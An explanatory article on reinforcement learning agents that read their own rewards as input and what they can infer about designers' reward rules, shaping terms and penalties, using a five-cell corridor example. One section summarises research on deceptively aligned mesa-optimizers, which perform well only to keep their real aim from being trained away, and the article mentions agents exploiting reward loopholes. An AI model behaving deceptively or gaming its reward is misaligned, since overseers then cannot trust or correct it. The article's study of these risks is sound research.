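# What agents that read their own rewards can learn about their designers

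## What does it mean for an agent to read its reward?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring program gives the result a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the software to get more reward next time. The people who design the scoring reward the outcome they want, and they usually add small rewards to guide the learning, penalties for damage, and a rule for when an attempt ends. Each addition reflects someone's decision about what matters or how learning might go wrong.

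Most trained systems never receive their rewards as input. The learning algorithm uses the rewards to change the system, then discards them. But some systems receive rewards as data along with their other observations, and for them a reward might also be evidence about the person who chose it. How good that evidence is depends on what goes into the reward.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, calls the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. In one of its examples, the agent is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The state is the situation on which the agent bases its choice, which for this robot is whether its charge is high or low. An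 action is a choice available to the agent, such as searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, or going back to recharge. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from states, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine which action it outputs for a given input.

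The reward is the number that follows each action. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, so a day with ten cans and one rescue comes to 7. An episode is one attempt, such as a game of chess, after which the agent starts afresh. Many designers also apply a discount factor, γ, which shrinks later rewards, much as most people would prefer £100 now to £100 next year. The return is then Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ = 1 means no discount. With γ = 0.9, a can two steps from now counts for 0.81 of a can now.

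The reward rule is the function that assigns a number to each step or outcome. The textbook chapter places this function outside the agent, because the function defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The chapter notes that agents still often know quite a bit about how their rewards arise, and it describes the boundary between agent and environment as "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge".

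### What designers add to the task reward

The same chapter advises designers to write a rule that rewards what they want done and to leave out their ideas about how to do it. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The part of the rule that marks success at the task itself is the task reward, and a designer who followed this advice would include nothing else.

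A single reward at the end of a long task gives the learner almost nothing to go on at the start, so designers often add a shaping term, an extra reward that guides learning towards the task. A parent who wants a good piano recital does the same by giving the child a coin for each evening of practice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this method to extra rewards of the wrong form. They also identified a form called potential-based shaping and proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

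To build one, the designer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, potential-based shaping works like a hiking club that pays members a coin for every metre they climb and takes one back for every metre they descend. A member who walks in a circle gains nothing. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so the shaping drops out of the total. No later step subtracts the potential added by the last one, so Φ must be 0 wherever an episode ends, including where a time limit cuts a training episode short. Otherwise the leftover potential would stay in the return and could change which policy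 is best.

Shaping terms in real projects may not cancel in this way. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping, which isn't guaranteed to cancel.

A penalty is a negative reward for a state, action or outcome the designer wants the agent to avoid. The textbook chapter gives the example of a robot arm that gets a reward of 1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty at every step for jerky movement.

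A termination rule is the condition under which an episode ends. For example, a driving examiner might stop the test at the first dangerous mistake. The rule is separate from the reward, but it determines which rewards the agent can still receive, so the same ending can be good or bad for the agent. Müller and Kudenko discuss tasks that pay an identical non-zero reward at every step. The agent does best by lasting as long as possible if that reward is positive, and by finishing as soon as it can if it is negative.

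### A corridor with five cells

A small example contains all of these pieces. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left or right, though moving left from cell 0 has no effect. Reaching cell 4 gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 1. The designer also adds a penalty of 0.2 for entering cell 2 and potential-based shaping, with Φ equal to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in cells 0 to 3 and 0 in cell 4. An agent that walks straight to the end collects the following rewards.

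| Step | Task reward | Shaping term | Penalty | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

"Always move right" is an optimal policy here, with or without the designer's two extras, the shaping and the penalty. Without them it earns 1, the maximum, and with them it earns 0.8. No policy beats 0.8, because every route to cell 4 passes through cell 2 and an agent that never reaches cell 4 never has a total above 0.1. So somebody who watches an agent follow the finished policy learns nothing about the extras. An agent whose input includes its rewards has some evidence of them. It receives 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, though not the three middle columns of the table, and at least two of those numbers look odd for a task that is only about reaching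 the end.

### Two routes from reward to agent

The textbook diagram has an arrow labeled "reward" running from the environment to the agent, which suggests that every agent sees its reward. But "agent" there covers both the learning algorithm and the policy, which can be separate pieces of code. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) notes a related ambiguity in the phrase "received" reward. The reward might be part of the agent's observation, the agent might be able to compute it from that observation, or an outside observer might supply it as an additional signal.

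Reward can affect a neural network by changing its weights. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a designer rewards a robot for picking up trash, the updates strengthen whatever computations led it to recognise trash, seek it out and put it away. The reward need never appear in the robot's input. A policy trained without reward in its input is a reward-blind policy.

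The other way for reward to reach an agent is through its input. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that choose each action from the current state and a context, such as the history so far of states, actions and rewards. Their weights stay fixed, but they can still get better at an unfamiliar task as the context grows, and the survey calls this in-context reinforcement learning. Any agent whose network receives reward values, or sums of them, as part of its input is a reward-reading agent, whether or not it improves in this way.

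A designer can train a network with rewards and also give it those same rewards as input as it acts. Each 0.7 at the end of the corridor then changes the network's weights and becomes part of the history that the network processes.

In the philosophy of mind, *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) similarly argues that natural agents' reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind is really trying to obtain. A signal from the retina is likewise evidence about an object's distance, but isn't the distance itself. The paper is about what a creature can learn from these signals about its own basic value, whereas a reward-reading agent's signals come from someone else's decisions. Its argument about natural minds also doesn't establish that trained networks treat rewards as evidence of anything.

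### Internalising an objective and modelling it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a base objective and a mesa-objective, which is directly relevant to the two routes. The base objective is what the training algorithm selects for, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. A trained network may itself search through possible plans for ones that score well by some internal standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal standard the mesa-objective. Training checks only what the network does, so the two objectives can differ without anyone noticing.

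Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. The reward depends only on the lamp, and the button is the only way to light it. A network whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can, so selection on behaviour cannot separate them. But the training environment contains the information needed to tell which goal is rewarded, because the high reward comes only after the delay and so must be due to the lamp. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to show how training can fail even when the information is available. An agent that reads its reward could use that information, because its input would include the reward's timing.

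The base objective might end up inside the network through internalisation or modelling. With internalisation, training pushes the mesa-objective towards the base objective until the network robustly pursues the same thing. With modelling, the network comes to represent the base objective as a fact about its situation, while its own objective may remain different. Hubinger and colleagues associate internalisation with information that flows in through optimisation, and they point out that information about the base objective could instead enter through the network's inputs.

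*Risks from Learned Optimization* warns that a network that models the base objective may become deceptively aligned, performing well on that objective only because doing so protects its real aim from being trained away. The paper gives three conditions for this. The network's objective must extend across updates to its weights; the network must be able to model the fact that it is being selected for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is; and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Rewards in the input could help with the second condition but do little for the other two, so reading rewards is far from sufficient for deception. The paper suggests that programmers might limit a system's access to information about the base objective, which is somewhat like proposals for systems without models of humans, but it says it is unclear how far this is possible.

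Whether information reaches a network through its weights or its input doesn't fully determine whether the network internalises it as an objective or only models it. Hubinger and colleagues note that optimising a network's weights can give it knowledge, such as expectations about which tasks are likely to come up, without affecting its objective. A network's objective can also come to "point to" its model of the base objective, in which case information from its input helps determine what it pursues. Finding rewards in an agent's input therefore doesn't show whether the agent wants reward.

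They do give reasons why training might favour modelling. A network that can look up parts of the objective during each run doesn't have to store all of it in its weights, though looking them up takes computing time. Memory that lasts across episodes would also help, since the network could then refine its model faster than weight updates change its objective. They call their analysis of these dynamics speculative, and in 2019 they described a network that stores state across episodes as "completely hypothetical". That was probably too strong even then, since Moeini and colleagues list agents from 2016 onwards that usually took histories of several episodes as input. By 2025, Moeini and colleagues called this kind of input the most common approach in one of the two main families of training methods they survey.

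### The rule, its parts and the purposes behind them

An agent that treats its rewards as evidence could learn from them at three levels, and success at one level does not imply success at the next.

The lowest level is knowing the reward rule, which means being able to predict the reward for any step. Even in the corridor, this takes more than one walk to the end. An agent that has only moved right has tried four of the eight possible moves, so it has no direct evidence that stepping back from cell 3 to cell 2 carries a penalty of 0.3.

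An agent that has tried every move knows the whole rule, but it knows only the total reward for each move, not the parts that make it up. A designer could have produced exactly the same rule by typing those totals into a table, with no thought of potentials or penalties. The split matters because the parts do different jobs. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes potential-based shaping as attractive because a simple task reward can express the intended behaviour while the shaping helps the learning converge. An agent that mistook every positive number in the corridor for task reward would conclude that its designer likes to have cells 1 and 3 visited, and that arriving at the end is worth 0.7.

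The level above the parts is their purposes, or why the designer included each one. Laud and DeJong, in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (2002), present shaping as a way to build "our prior beliefs of the final policy" into the learner. If the corridor's potentials serve that purpose, they record a belief about the route, and the designer may not care about cell 3 at all. Penalties are harder to interpret. The penalty on cell 2 might be there because the floor is wet, or because other people use that stretch of corridor. It might also be a repair to an earlier version of the reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes a usual process in which designers start with a simple stand-in for what they want, watch the agent find an unintended way to score well, and then refine the reward. A penalty added this way responds to an earlier agent's behaviour, which the present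 agent may never have observed.

Knowing the reward rule perfectly would not close this gap, because the rule can be a poor statement of what its designer wanted. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the base objective to the programmers' intentions the outer alignment problem, and treat it as separate from anything that happens inside the network. Bowling and colleagues also let the designer's preferences be about the designer's own observations, which may include more than the agent's. The designer could see the wet floor in cell 2 even if no state the agent receives includes it.

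## Which agents take rewards as input, and what exactly do they see?

An agent's designers decide whether its network receives its rewards, and in what form. Many agents get each reward as it arrives. Others get a total of the rewards still to come, or a line of text explaining where the number came from. The designers also decide whether the agent's memory outlasts the episode. An agent that walks straight down the corridor, for example, earns 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. If its memory doesn't outlast the episode, it never reads the 0.7, because that reward arrives after its last action.

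### Recurrent networks with a memory for rewards

The earliest of these agents come from meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces two approaches. Gradient-based methods train starting weights that a few more updates can adapt to a new task. Rewards in the new task change the weights, so the policy need not take rewards as input. Memory-based methods rely on in-context reinforcement learning instead. The paper calls RL², a 2016 system, the first landmark of these memory-based methods.

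Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, built the system around a recurrent network, which processes one step of input at a time and carries an internal state forward as its memory. One step of input contains:

- the new state, or an observation if the agent can't see the whole state
- the action the agent has just taken
- the reward for that action
- a termination flag, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise

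On the last step of the corridor, the network would receive "cell 4", "right", 0.7 and 1. It then starts another episode of the same task with its internal state intact, so it can still use the 0.7. The state resets only when the task changes. Duan and colleagues also tried clearing part of the state after every episode, but found no improvement.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the network to maximise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. An agent with this objective can spend its first episode exploring if that leads to more reward overall. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the agent still takes rewards as input, so the environment has to keep computing them for as long as the agent is in use. A policy that doesn't take rewards as input can run without the reward code once training ends.

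Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, each of which gives a reward with an unknown probability. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² averaged a total reward of 83.5. Random choice averaged 49.9, and an approximation of the Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy from statistics, averaged 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9, less than the Gittins approximation's 463.7.

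Duan and colleagues' maze experiment is more relevant to designers' choices, because its reward rule has several parts. The agent gets 1 for reaching a target, −0.001 for hitting a wall and −0.04 for every time step. They say the −0.04 is meant to encourage the agent to reach the target faster. The network receives only one number per step, without that explanation. If the penalties simply add up, hitting a wall gives it −0.041.

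*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) described a very similar agent the same year. The agent received its previous action and reward as input, along with an observation, a count of the steps so far, or both, depending on the task. The algorithm that adjusted the agent's weights also used this reward. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the input, performance on the bandit problems fell to chance. They gave the network no termination flag and reset its memory at the start of each new task.

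### AdA and AMAGO

Later agents use a transformer instead of a recurrent memory, which lets them directly access any earlier item in their input. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, DeepMind, 2023) describes a large-scale example, AdA, which acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. At each step, AdA receives a camera image, an encoding of the goal, what it is holding, the previous action, the previous reward, and information about the time and the current attempt. It also receives the task's "production rules", such as which two objects turn into something else when they come close together. The designers can hide some or all of these rules, and AdA then has to discover them by experiment.

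AdA's reward has no shaping terms. AdA gets a reward only when it satisfies the goal, which is already in its input, so it can learn from the reward whether it has succeeded but little more about what the designers asked for. It also learns little from when an attempt ends, because every attempt lasts for a preset time between 10 and 40 seconds, whatever the agent does. However, part of the system is trained to predict rewards up to four steps ahead, which gives it a direct incentive to model when they come. None of the other training methods described so far includes a target like this.

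*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) presents a similar open-source agent. Its transformer receives observations, actions, rewards and a flag for each reset. Designers can also add a goal, which might be a sequence of instructions such as "fetch the key, then open the door".

AMAGO's training software can change the rewards in the agent's input after an episode. Suppose the agent fetches the key, never finds the door, and wanders over to a window. The software can rewrite the instruction as "fetch the key, then go to the window" and replay the episode with every reward recomputed to match. This gives the learning algorithm successes to learn from in tasks where the agent would otherwise succeed very rarely. Some of the rewards the network reads during training therefore belong to an instruction that the software wrote afterwards. They still match the goal in the input, but nobody wanted the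 agent to visit the window. After training, the environment supplies the rewards for the agent's actual instruction.

*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) lists agents for robot-like bodies and for locomotion among recent systems that adapt with fixed weights. The paper's own experiment tests a network that estimates how much reward a given policy will earn but doesn't choose actions. The experiment uses 300 random tasks with different dynamics, policies and reward functions. The network has the same weights for every task, so it can adjust its estimates to a new one only through its input.

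### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, found a way to get a similar result without training the transformer by reinforcement learning at all. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks, and saved everything that happened, from the first clumsy attempts to the final competent ones. For their grid worlds they collected 2,000 of these learning histories. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards that came before it, by minimising

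−Σ log P(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t),

where h_{t−1} is the history up to the previous step and o_t is the current observation. The actions in a history get better as it goes on, so the transformer can predict them well only if it can tell how a learner would improve on what it has done so far.

After training, the transformer starts a new task with an empty context. It picks an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the software adds them to the context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. In tests with different context lengths, the transformer needed a context that could hold two to four episodes to become a near-optimal learner.

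Rewards trained the original learners, but they never adjusted the transformer's weights. The transformer was trained purely by imitation and receives rewards only as input. Because the formula above scores only its predicted actions, it was not directly trained to predict rewards.

In Dark Room, one of the test tasks, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and knows its own coordinates, but not where the goal is. It gets 1 whenever it is on the goal and 0 otherwise, so rewards are its only evidence of the goal's location. Laskin and colleagues also trained a second transformer, with the same design and reward format, on expert behaviour alone. Its performance in Dark Room stayed flat or got worse. The experts already knew where to go, so its training data contained no examples of searching. An agent can therefore receive rewards as input without being able to learn a task from them.

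The histories contain no termination flag. In Dark Room, every episode lasts 20 steps and the next one begins at the centre, so the agent could infer from a sudden jump in its coordinates that an episode has ended, but nothing more. In another task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for finding an invisible key and another 1 for opening an invisible door. The two rewards look the same in the input, and nothing marks the key as a step towards the door.

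More recently, *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin et al., 2025) used algorithm distillation to train a single model that works across several domains with fixed weights.

### Choosing the best action from a set of examples

A decision-pretrained transformer learns from the right answers instead of from the progress of a learner. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained one as follows:

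1. Pick a task at random.
2. Collect a set of transitions from it, each made up of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The behaviour that produced them can be random, expert or anything in between.
3. Pick a query state and work out the optimal action there.
4. Train the transformer to output that action when it receives the transitions and the query state.

In the corridor, the set might contain (0, right, 1, 0.1) and (1, right, 2, −0.1). If the query is cell 3, the correct answer is "right". The designer computes this answer from the complete reward rule, including every shaping term and penalty. But the answer is only an action, and here it would be the same without those terms and penalties.

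After training, the source of the rewards depends on how people use the model. In offline use, the model receives an existing set of transitions, and another agent may have earned the rewards in it earlier. In online use, the set starts empty and the model fills it with its own experience, so the rewards come from the environment it is acting in. Lee and colleagues assume fixed-length episodes and leave termination flags out of the transitions.

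Bandit problems have no states to record, so each example contains only an action and a reward. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied models with this input. If the arms never change, the order of the pulls carries no information about which arm is best. Yet the models' action probabilities shifted systematically when Chen, Du and colleagues reordered the examples or altered them in other ways that left the evidence about the arms unchanged. The models seem to be sensitive to the order of rewards as well as their values. The original design outputs only actions, which don't directly show what reward the model predicts, so Chen, Du and colleagues had to add a second output for rewards to run one of their tests.

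This family has grown quickly in 2026. *Vintix II* (2026) applies decision pretraining to 209 training tasks in 10 domains, with more than 700 million transitions and another 46 tasks held back for testing. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) replaces the optimal action with a different training target. Its transformer estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts well. The target for the action taken at step t is

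y_t = r_t + max_a′ Q̂(x_{t+1}, a′),

which adds the reward just received to the transformer's own estimate of the best it can do from the next step on, where x_{t+1} is the context at that point. Observed rewards thus help to shape the weights during training, and after training the software also appends each new one to the context. A network that has to estimate totals of reward has more reason to track their size than one that only has to name the best action.

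### Asking for a return

Return-conditioned models receive a different quantity altogether. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, wanted their model to choose actions according to the result a user asks for, and past rewards are an awkward way to express a request. They therefore replaced the reward at each step with the return-to-go,

R̂_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T,

where T is the last step of the episode. One step of input consists of a return-to-go, a state and an action, plus an encoding of the time step. For the walk down the corridor, the returns-to-go are 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. The second is 0.7 because the agent has already collected 0.1, and the third goes back up because the agent has just paid a net 0.1 in cell 2.

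Training uses recorded episodes. Each episode's outcome is already known, so the software can compute the return-to-go at every step and train the transformer to predict the action that went with it. In use, the outcome isn't known yet, so a person enters a target, such as 0.8, as the first return-to-go, and the model outputs an action meant to achieve it. After each action, the software subtracts the environment's reward from the target, so later numbers in the input depend on both what the person requested and what the agent has earned since.

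When the episode ends, the software stops querying the model and gives it no termination flag. The program subtracts the final reward from the target, but the model never processes the result. Individual rewards appear only as differences between successive returns-to-go, which affects how much of a shaping term the model could detect.

### Why the survey leaves out the decision transformer

Moeini and colleagues exclude the decision transformer from their survey of in-context reinforcement learning, even though it works with fixed weights and its input depends on rewards. They require an agent to perform better as it accumulates experience in its context, and the original decision transformer doesn't show this improvement. They also cite a proof that a model with only one trajectory in its context can't, without strong assumptions, outperform the policies that produced its training data.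 Such a model also can't combine the good parts of several poor attempts.

Chen, Lu and colleagues report one result that seems to contradict this. They trained a model only on random walks around a small graph, asked it for the highest possible return, and got the shortest paths. The simplicity of the graph may partly explain this improvement on the training data. But the survey requires a different kind of improvement. The model does well because of what the user asks for, and ten more attempts would not teach it anything about the graph.

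Laskin and colleagues blame the short context. They put it at 10 to 17 steps in the Atari experiments, although the *Decision Transformer* paper gives 30 to 50 steps, each of which takes up three items of input. An Atari game can last for thousands of steps, so with either context length the model rarely sees a whole attempt. They add that a target return helps little if the agent doesn't yet know the task. If someone asks for a return of 10 in Dark Room, the agent still has to find the goal.

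The decision transformer is nonetheless a reward-reading agent, since its network receives sums of rewards. Some later return-conditioned models meet the survey's requirement by putting several episodes in the context. Moeini and colleagues describe ways to choose the target for these models when no user supplies one, such as taking the highest return in the stored data or in the current context. One method trains a second network to predict the return-to-go from the history so far, so the number in the input is a forecast that no person chose.

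### Rewards in words

Language agents read their results as text. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug edits a file and runs the project's tests, and a program adds the output to the agent's context before it chooses its next action. The input at each step is whatever text has arrived since the last action, such as a score out of 100, a list of failed tests, or an error message. Developers usually train the underlying model on large amounts of text, then often use reinforcement learning on graded tasks. In use, the feedback can come from a test suite, another model that acts as a grader, or a person who types "this is too slow".

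Text can carry the same information as a numerical reward and nothing more. For the second step of the corridor, an agent might read:

"Reward: −0.1"

Or it might read a labelled breakdown:

"Progress bonus: 0.1. Wet floor penalty: −0.2. Total: −0.1"

If the agent saw only the total, it would have to infer that −0.1 is the sum of a bonus and a penalty. The breakdown shows both parts, and the name "wet floor" suggests why the penalty exists. A designer could also print the separate numbers without their names. The agent would then know that this reward has one positive part and one negative part, but would have no hint of what either was for.

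A designer could give a numerical agent the same breakdown, with a separate input for each part of the reward. RL² could have received the maze's wall penalty and time penalty as two numbers. But an agent trained only on mazes would have to learn from experience what each number tends to correlate with, whereas a language model has already learned something about what wet floors are and why people avoid walking on them.

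Programmers write the labels, so the labels can be inaccurate or uninformative. A programmer may call a term "bonus" because it is positive, even though earning it is the whole purpose of the task. A label such as "penalty_2" gives almost no information, and a label may stay the same after somebody changes the code it describes. The labelled breakdown therefore describes the reward rule, and that description can be wrong even when the program reports the total correctly.

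Test results and error messages can reveal parts of the reward rule even when they include no score. A failed test named "rejects_negative_ages" shows what one check is for, and a message like "expected 7, got 6" shows the answer that a check accepts. If the grader counts passing tests, each of these messages describes part of the reward rule, which the agent may learn before it has earned any reward from that part.

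The text an agent reads may differ from the reward that trains it. Developers can show it a few tests and keep others hidden for the final grade. They can also run the grader only after the agent has finished, in which case the score may update the model's weights without ever appearing in its context, as with the walker who never reads the 0.7. The score becomes input only if somebody puts it back into the context and lets the agent continue or try again. Similarly, an agent that runs out of time learns about the limit only if a message mentions it.

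### The formats side by side

The entries below describe the usual designs, and a designer could add a flag or a separate penalty signal to any of them.

| Family | Reward signal in the input | Are single steps visible? | Is termination visible? | Are the parts labelled? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-reinforcement learners | The reward for each step | Yes | RL² and AMAGO receive a flag; AdA receives information about time and attempts | No |
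| Algorithm distillation | The reward for each step, over several episodes | Yes | No flag, though a jump back to the start may give it away | No |
| Decision-pretrained transformers | The reward in each example transition | Yes | No flag; episodes have a fixed length | No |
| Return-conditioned models | A target return, minus the rewards so far | Only as differences between successive returns-to-go | No flag | No |
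| Language agents | Text, such as scores, test results and error messages | If feedback arrives after each step | If the text mentions it | Sometimes |

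## What can an agent work out from the rewards it sees?

An agent that explored the whole corridor and remembered every reward would know the reward rule, but it still couldn't work out how the rule divides into parts. Even a perfect reasoner would face this limit, and real networks may learn much less. The examples below assume that the agent reads each reward exactly as the program computes it, without noise or clipping.

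### What shaping leaves behind in a policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping, which adds a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward rule, leaves the optimal policies the same however the environment responds to the agent's actions. They also proved the converse, that adding a term of any other form changes the optimal policies in some environment. Their proof of the converse allowed for environments in which any state might lead directly to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that the converse often still holds when the designer can rule some moves out, for example because a robot can't jump across a grid.

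The guarantee itself has a short proof. Let Q(s, a) be the Q-value of action a in state s, or the total reward to expect from it. Along any path of T steps from s, the shaping terms add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s), where s_T is the state at the end of the path. If the episode ends there, Φ(s_T) is 0, and in an endless task γ^T shrinks that part to nothing. What remains is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

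where Q′ is the value with shaping included. Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so shaping lowers every option in a state by the same amount. In cell 3 of the corridor, moving right is worth 1 without shaping. Moving left is worth 0.8, because the agent pays 0.2 to enter cell 2 before it comes back. With shaping, these values become 0.7 and 0.5, and the gap is still 0.2.

An optimal reward-blind policy therefore reveals nothing about Φ, and nor do some policies that make mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones, with odds that depend only on the gaps between their values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that potential-based shaping does not change this kind of policy either.

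A half-trained policy, by contrast, can have preferences that come from Φ. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping with one that receives none but starts with Φ as its first estimate of the Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout learning. Suppose the learner without shaping starts with estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for cells 1, 2 and 3, and tries each direction once from cell 2. Moving right raises its estimate for that move towards 0.3, and moving left lowers its estimate for that move towards 0.1. It now prefers to go right, although it has never reached cell 4. If training stopped here, the preference would come entirely from Φ. An observer would have trouble recognising this from the policy, because a reward at the end of the corridor could produce the same preference.

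Extra rewards that aren't potential-based can affect even a fully trained policy. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) studied agents whose training rewards need not appear in their transcripts. Some of these rewards score the final outcome and others score each step. They proved that training on step scores is safe only if the actions that are best under the scores are also best for the outcome, in every situation the agent might be in. Potential-based scores meet this condition when the designer adds them to an outcome reward. A score based only on the latest tool result can fail to meet it, since earlier results may change which action is best. When Wu and colleagues trained models on different rewards, the models learned different ways of making decisions. In a pretrained language model, these differences persisted when the researchers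 paraphrased the text it read.

### Walking in loops

An agent that reads its rewards can detect the corridor's penalty by stepping to a neighbouring cell and back. Going from cell 0 to cell 1 gives 0.1 and returning gives −0.1, so the round trip sums to 0. Going from cell 1 to cell 2 gives −0.1 and returning gives another −0.1, so this round trip sums to −0.2.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) present the same sum as a safeguard for designers. With γ = 1, shaping should add up to zero around every closed loop, because otherwise an agent might repeat the loop to collect reward. An agent can use the same test to infer that, if the rewards around a loop don't add up to zero, they include something besides potential-based shaping. The trip from cell 2 to cell 3 and back also totals −0.2, while the round trip between cells 0 and 1 totals zero, so the agent can work out that the extra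 penalty has to do with cell 2.

Discounting complicates the test slightly, because with γ below 1 the shaping around a loop of T steps adds up to (γ^T − 1)Φ(s), which usually isn't zero. The agent can instead compare two routes that have the same start, end and length. From cell 1, it can step to cell 0 and back, or to cell 2 and back. Both trips take two steps, so they contain the same total discounted shaping, and their returns differ only by the 0.2 penalty. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair of routes a diamond. They also proved a converse for discounted rewards. If, for every state, all endless paths from that state have the same return, then the whole reward rule is potential-based shaping for some Φ.

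To make this comparison, the agent has to know the discount factor γ. But γ is part of the learning algorithm, and none of the usual input formats for reward-reading agents includes it.

Designers can also let the potential change over time, and Jenner and colleagues extend their framework to such potentials. When an agent goes round a loop and returns to the same cell, the cell's potential may have changed, so the total reward can differ from zero even without a penalty. To detect a penalty, the agent would need to try both routes at the same point in different episodes, so its memory has to outlast an episode.

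### Two accounts of the same rewards

The agent can tell from the loops that the designer penalizes visits to cell 2, but not which moves carry the penalty. In the real corridor, the penalty is 0.2 for each move into cell 2. If the designer instead set a penalty of 0.1 for each move into or out of cell 2, and set the potentials of cells 0 to 3 to 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the agent would read exactly the same rewards.

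| Move | Reward | Shaping with entry penalty | Entry penalty | Shaping with two-way toll | Two-way toll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 to 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 to 2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 to 4 (plus a task reward of 1) | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

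An agent that has made all seven moves can predict every reward in the table. More moves won't help it tell whether those rewards come from the entry penalty or the toll, because both give the same reward for every move.

Endless other accounts fit the same rewards, because the agent can choose any set of potentials, subtract the shaping they would produce, and treat the rest as the task reward and penalties. For example, if it adds 0.5 to the potentials of cells 0 to 3, the account still fits as long as the task reward is 1.5. The loop test can't rule this out, since the agent never comes back from cell 4. All these accounts have the same totals around closed loops, so the agent can be sure that going into cell 2 and back out lowers its total reward by 0.2.

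The ambiguity also affects time penalties. Duan and colleagues' maze gives a reward of −0.04 per step, which could reflect a preference for speed or come from shaping. Suppose γ is 0.99, the episode ends at the target, and every other state has a potential of 4. Shaping alone then gives 0.99 × 4 − 4 = −0.04 at each step before the last and −4 on the last step. A designer who used this shaping with a task reward of 4.96 would produce the same rewards as one who used a time penalty of 0.04 with a task reward of 1.

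In an extreme case, shaping can hide the task reward completely. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that if the designer sets Φ(s) to the best total reward available from s, the best total in the shaped task is zero everywhere. In the corridor without its penalty and with γ = 0.9, this makes the potentials of cells 0 to 3 about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every move to the right gives a reward of 0, including the one that finishes the task, while moving left from cells 1, 2 and 3 gives about −0.15, −0.17 and −0.19. The agent can tell from these rewards which moves are mistakes and how bad they are, even though it never gets a positive reward for reaching the end.

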